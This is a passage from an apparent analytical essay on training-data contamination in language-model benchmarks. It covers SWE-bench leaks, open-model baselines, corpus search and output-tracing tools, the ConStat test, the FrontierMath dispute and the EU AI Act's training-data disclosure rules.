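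Leaked knowledge raises scores that bad tests have lowered. If nobody could pass those 82 tasks without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%. OpenAI did not estimate how many points the leaks added. It could have searched its own training corpus, but the evidence it published comes from getting models to reproduce benchmark material from memory.

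Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". When Epoch AI runs the benchmark, it deletes the later history of each project so that models can't look up the human fix. OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, where leaks seemed rarer and no model could recite a complete fix. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken, a problem separate from leaks.

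### Problems that had no answer to leak

Open mathematical problems avoid most of these difficulties. Lean, a proof-checking program, verifies every step of a formal proof, so a proof it accepts is correct whatever was in the model's training data. And if nobody had solved the problem before, the model can't have copied the solution.

In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) discusses OpenAI's October proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best solution to certain hard problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years on the conjecture, said that the proof contains a completely new construction. This is generalization by any ordinary standard. Human mathematicians also build on earlier work, so it still counts even though the training data surely contained related methods and a new problem may resemble an old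 one more than anyone notices.

Establishing where a method came from is harder, as the dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, shows. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that these equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic (*Why would you ruin your career?*, Live Science, 2026). OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the preceding two months, but OpenAI says that his prompts could not have influenced its model.

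Both sides may be sincere, and an outsider cannot check their accounts. The proof is correct either way, but the dispute affects how much of the discovery to credit to the model. In 2023 the worry was that researchers were handing over their benchmarks in prompts. Now they may also be handing over unpublished ideas, which a search of the public web would not find.

We also can't infer much about a particular benchmark score from a famous proof. A model could prove a theorem and still have gained 15 points on a programming test from leaked fixes. Companies choose which successes to announce, and they can put enormous effort into each. The Navier–Stokes proof took about 100 years of agent time if all 10,000 agents ran for the full 88 hours. A benchmark score, by contrast, usually measures how well a model does on a typical question in one or a few attempts.

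Forecasting contests come closer to that, because they include many questions and count the failures. AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, as AFP (2026) reports in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. In a separate comparison on questions from May to August, a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson (2026) in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. In spring 2025 the gap had been 20 points. Leaked answers can't explain the improvement. Knowledge of how similar events usually turn out can explain part of it, but human forecasters rely on that too.

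Success on new problems doesn't guarantee that a model is reliable on simple ones. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that some model had previously got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to answer correctly across repeated tries and close variants of each question. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure how well a model can perform and hide how poorly it sometimes does.

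Ordinary unreliability could explain that gap, although memorization could too, since the variants changed the questions. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets five answers in a row right only 86% of the time.

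## What Rogers asks researchers and developers to do, and the alternatives

Researchers can meet several of Rogers' demands without cooperation from AI companies. The best known is a rule Rogers proposed in 2023 for papers that compare models: "That which is not open and reasonably reproducible cannot be considered a requisite baseline." Authors can still test GPT-4, but the rule is meant to stop reviewers from rejecting papers that leave it out.

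### The rule on baselines

Rogers had some influence over peer review in NLP. Rogers and Isabelle Augenstein wrote a guide for reviewers, which Rogers, Boyd-Graber and Okazaki (2023) adapted for the field's main conference. *ACL'23 Peer Review Policies* told reviewers that a paper can make a contribution without beating the best existing system. ACL Rolling Review, which organizes reviewing for several NLP conferences, now includes an item on closed models, with no named author, in its list of common reviewing mistakes. Reviewers may ask for a comparison with a closed model only if it bears directly on the paper's claim, and authors can report reviewers who ignore this.

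The condition about the paper's claim is sensible, but it is awkward to apply when a paper claims to beat every existing translation system. A comparison with closed systems is then clearly relevant. By Rogers' argument, it is also uninformative, because nobody can tell what those systems were trained on. A narrower claim would be better.

Rogers and Luccioni also object to the cost. Academics who test a commercial model do unpaid work for its owner and also pay to use the model, often out of public grants. One American researcher, whose lab capped its spending on OpenAI's API at $10,000 a month, told them that it would sometimes have spent more without the cap. Labs that can't afford such tests are at a disadvantage if reviewers expect them.

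Rogers and Luccioni make an exception for audits and red-teaming (attempts to make a model misbehave), because these study the commercial product itself. For other work they recommend models that are open-source or at least downloadable, and name FLAN-T5, BLOOM, LLaMA and Falcon. This is looser than the 2023 essay, whose definition makes Llama 2 a closed model because Meta described its training data only in general terms. Their advice to use the most transparent model available is easier to follow, but a leaked benchmark can inflate Llama 2's score just as it can GPT-4's.

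### Searching a training corpus

Rogers demands that developers document their corpora and make them searchable, so that outsiders can measure train-test overlap themselves instead of having to distrust every score. *The ROOTS Search Tool* (Piktus, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) describes an example that Rogers and Luccioni helped build, a search engine for ROOTS, the 1.6-terabyte corpus that BLOOM's developers assembled to train the model.

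The tool has two search modes. Exact search uses a suffix array, an index that sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it, so a phrase can be looked up like a word in a dictionary. Fuzzy search splits the corpus into passages of up to 128 words and ranks them by the words they share with the query. Anyone can paste in a sample of test questions to check whether they appear in the corpus. Such a check had already shown that BLOOM should not be tested on XNLI, a multilingual benchmark in which models judge whether one sentence follows from another.

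Search can also expose gaps in the documentation. ROOTS officially contains 46 natural languages, but Piktus and colleagues also found text in Danish and Ukrainian, which are not among them. A researcher who trusted the official list and tested BLOOM on Danish would have mistaken the result for its performance on a language it had never seen.

Finding a text in the corpus doesn't show that the model learned it. BLOOM could complete the "To be or not to be" speech from *Hamlet*, which appears in at least 47 places in ROOTS, but not a less famous line from *Macbeth*, which appears in at least seven. Its wrong ending for that line, "to do good is to do harm", was not in the corpus, but Piktus and colleagues found dozens of passages with "good" and "harm" close together, often in the phrase "do more harm than good". They thought these passages were the likely source, which is a reasonable guess,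 but one that searching the corpus can't confirm.

A search that finds nothing is also weak evidence that a question wasn't in the training data. The 2023 version of exact search required the same capitals and punctuation, so it could miss a leaked question because of one extra comma. Fuzzy search allows for small changes but still depends on shared words, so it will miss many semantic duplicates.

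The tool shows users only short snippets, so they have no practical way to reconstruct the corpus. A company that won't release its data could therefore offer the same service without giving the corpus away. Outsiders would have to trust that the index was complete. They would also reveal their test questions by searching for them, so the service would work better for public benchmarks than for private ones.

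### Tracing outputs to their sources

Rogers and Luccioni also ask for methods that link a model's output to the evidence for it in the training data, because without them nobody can tell whether an ability is "emergent" in the demanding sense. In January 2024 the IT University of Copenhagen announced a grant of about €940,000 for Rogers's project on this, PlagAIrism, which aims to get generative AI to cite its training data. Rogers said that such methods could change the discussion about how to credit and pay the people who wrote the texts. They would be just as useful for evaluation, since a reader could see whether the training data behind a correct answer included a near-copy of the question.

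*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does part of this for corpora of trillions of tokens. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the tool starts from each word of an output and finds the longest run of text that also appears verbatim in the corpus. It then discards any run that lies inside a longer one. For a short biography of the singer Celine Dion, the matches included her date of birth and a passage about her winning the 1988 Eurovision Song Contest.

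*Understanding AI from the Inside* goes too far in presenting this as a way to identify memorized content. One of the matches was "performing at a young age and gained", which could come from the biography of almost any singer. A verbatim match shows that the words were in the corpus, and a long match makes copying plausible, but the model may have learned the fact from a different page.

Rewording also makes it harder for OLMoTrace to find the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) compares it with a rival method on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did better on fragments of seven tokens, but on fragments longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 points lower on a measure that rewards ranking the true source first. Each new name breaks the match, and the short pieces that remain appear in many other programs.

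To find out whether some text caused an ability, a researcher has to change the corpus and train the model again, as Dai and colleagues did with Wikipedia sentences. Müller-Eberstein, Van Der Goot and Rogers (2025) built *DECAF*, a framework for setting up such experiments. They added 28 layers of grammatical annotation to BabyLM, a corpus of 115 million words, and indexed the resulting 1.1 billion annotations. A researcher can then select text by its grammar and could, for example, remove every sentence with a relative clause, train a model on the rest and test it on relative clauses. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues used *DECAF* to prepare training data for a small study of gender bias.

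This kind of experiment can establish what a small model needs in order to learn something, but not whether a model trained on trillions of words needs the same thing. DECAF can select only for features that someone has annotated.

The experiment with relative clauses also shows why Rogers and Luccioni want tests to target specific kinds of language processing. If a model scores 80% on "question answering", it is hard to say what it has learned or what evidence to look for in its corpus. A test of relative clauses makes both clear, but it covers very little of what people use language models for. A general evaluation would therefore need many such tests and some principle for choosing them.

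In *Research directions*, a page about current work, Rogers describes plans for a benchmark that rewards systems for generalizing rather than memorizing, and for a suite that caps the amount of training and test data. The cap is meant to encourage efficiency, but it would also leave far less text to search for overlap.

### The strongest models are closed

An obvious objection is that the strongest and most widely used models are closed. Researchers who study only models with public training data, such as the Allen Institute's, may learn a great deal about systems that few people use and that lack the abilities most in need of explanation.

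Rogers' rule doesn't forbid research on closed models. ACL Rolling Review's guidelines add that it is a mistake to assume that only the "best" models can be used to answer scientific questions, since many important questions need more openness than those models offer. This is convincing for questions such as how much evidence a model needs to learn a grammatical pattern. It is much less convincing for abilities that only the strongest models have, such as finding a difficult proof, because researchers can't study how a model does something by using one that can't do it.

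Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, dispute the premise. They argue that closed models generally don't allow the reliable comparison needed to know that one performs best, so reported performance alone is no reason to choose a closed model over an open-weight one. That is a good reply when "best" means a few points on a benchmark, but a weak one when the evidence is a computer-checked proof of a famous open problem.

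Their case against closed models rests mainly on three problems other than contamination:

- A company can change or withdraw a model at any time. Between March and June 2023, the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at recognizing prime numbers changed by up to 60%.
- A commercial product may contain hidden instructions, filters, web search or a calculator, so a correct sum may not be the language model's own work.
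- Users usually see only the output text. With an open-weight model, a researcher can check whether it considers leaves a more likely stuffing for an improvised pillow than water. A closed model may reveal only its first choice, which could be neither.

Downloading a model solves most of this, so Michaelov and colleagues rate open-weight models as sufficient for evaluating and comparing models. They also acknowledge that unknown overlap between training and test data can be a substantial confound. Rogers' argument implies that this confound should count for more than it does in their rating, since the overlap is still unknown after a model is downloaded.

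Michaelov and colleagues accept the use of closed models to study how people interact with AI products or what harm the products do, and to produce solutions that someone can check, such as mathematical proofs. They also accept a high score as an existence proof that some system can perform a task at that level, and as an unstable "upper baseline" for more open models. Rogers concedes the narrower point that some combination of methods and data reaches the score.

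The narrower version is safer. A checked proof shows that a system can prove the theorem, but a score of 70% on a leaked benchmark doesn't show that any system can solve 70% of such problems. A closed model's 70% can still help show that another model is better. Suppose a new model with a clean, public training corpus scores 75% on the same benchmark. If the researchers prompted the closed model competently, and leaks can only have raised its score, the new model is better on that test. If the new model scores 65%, nobody can say which is better.

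### What outsiders have to trust instead

Several methods could substitute for opening the training corpus, but each requires outsiders to trust someone or something else. The simplest is to keep the test secret. Outsiders then have to trust whoever keeps it and, if the model runs on its owner's servers, trust the owner not to save the questions.

The dispute over FrontierMath showed how both kinds of trust can fail. OpenAI funded the benchmark and had promised only verbally not to train on it. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, when no earlier model had passed 2%. Epoch AI disclosed OpenAI's funding only then, and in January 2025 it emerged that some mathematicians who had written problems had not known about it. Epoch AI's remedy was to withhold from OpenAI the solutions to a smaller set of problems. In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the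 version of o3 that OpenAI had released, which scored about 10%. OpenAI had tested a different version, with more computing power and on a partly different set of problems, so the gap is not evidence that it broke its promise. No public evidence shows that it did, but outsiders had no way to check.

Encryption protects against a smaller danger, accidental copying. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (2023), by Alon Jacovi and colleagues, advised benchmark makers to encrypt their test files and publish the key with them, so that web crawlers collect only unreadable text. This doesn't stop a developer from decrypting the files, or a user from decrypting them and pasting the questions into a chatbot.

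Developers can also search their own corpora and publish the overlap. In 2024 Andy Zhang and colleagues, in *Language Model Developers Should Report Train-Test Overlap*, examined 30 models. They found that for five of them, the developers had published overlap figures and their method. Another four had openly licensed training data that others could search. Such a report is better than none, and a developer can search data that nobody else has. But readers have to trust the developer's honesty and choice of method, and Singh and colleagues found that a stricter matching rule could halve the share of questions flagged.

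ConStat, a statistical test by Jasper Dekoninck, Mark Müller and Martin Vechev (2024), needs no access to training data. It redefines contamination as an artificially high score that doesn't generalize to comparable benchmarks. ConStat compares a model's score on a public benchmark with its score on a reference benchmark, such as a reworded version or a different benchmark for the same skill. It uses other models' scores to estimate the expected relation between the two. For example, if models that score 50% on the reference benchmark usually score about 55% on the public one, a model that scores 50% on the reference and 70% on the public benchmark is about 15 points above the expected score. ConStat estimates whether chance could account for that difference.

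This comes close to Rogers' question of what a model generalizes to, and it requires little trust in the developer. The result depends instead on the reference test and the other models. If the reference test has leaked too, or the other models have trained on the same benchmark, the excess shrinks or disappears. The choice of reference test also determines what counts as generalization. Using new MuSR questions as the reference would not have revealed the inflation that Spiesberger and colleagues suspected, but using a different reasoning test might have. Even when ConStat finds an excess, it can't identify the data responsible.

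The arrangement that requires the least trust is a private test that its keeper runs offline on a downloaded model. The developer never sees the questions, though some may still resemble something in the training data. This isn't possible with a closed model unless the company hands it over.

### What the law makes developers disclose

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The requirement took effect in August 2025 for new models, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for older ones. Under the European Commission's template, companies report the size of the training data in broad ranges, name the large public datasets they used and describe other sources. For text collected from the web, most companies must list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken from each.

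Some of these disclosures are relevant to contamination. A company must state whether it trained on users' conversations with its models and whether it used machine-written text, which are two of the less visible ways test items can get into training data. If it names a dataset that anyone can download, outsiders can search that part of the training data.

But researchers could not use the summary to check the whole corpus for overlap with test data. If a company lists GitHub, readers learn that its model may have been trained on fixes from SWE-bench Verified, but not which ones. A small website that hosts a benchmark may fall outside the top 10% and not be listed. The Act also lets the Commission's AI Office request more detailed documentation of the training data, but this documentation is not public, and a description of a corpus can't be searched for a test question.
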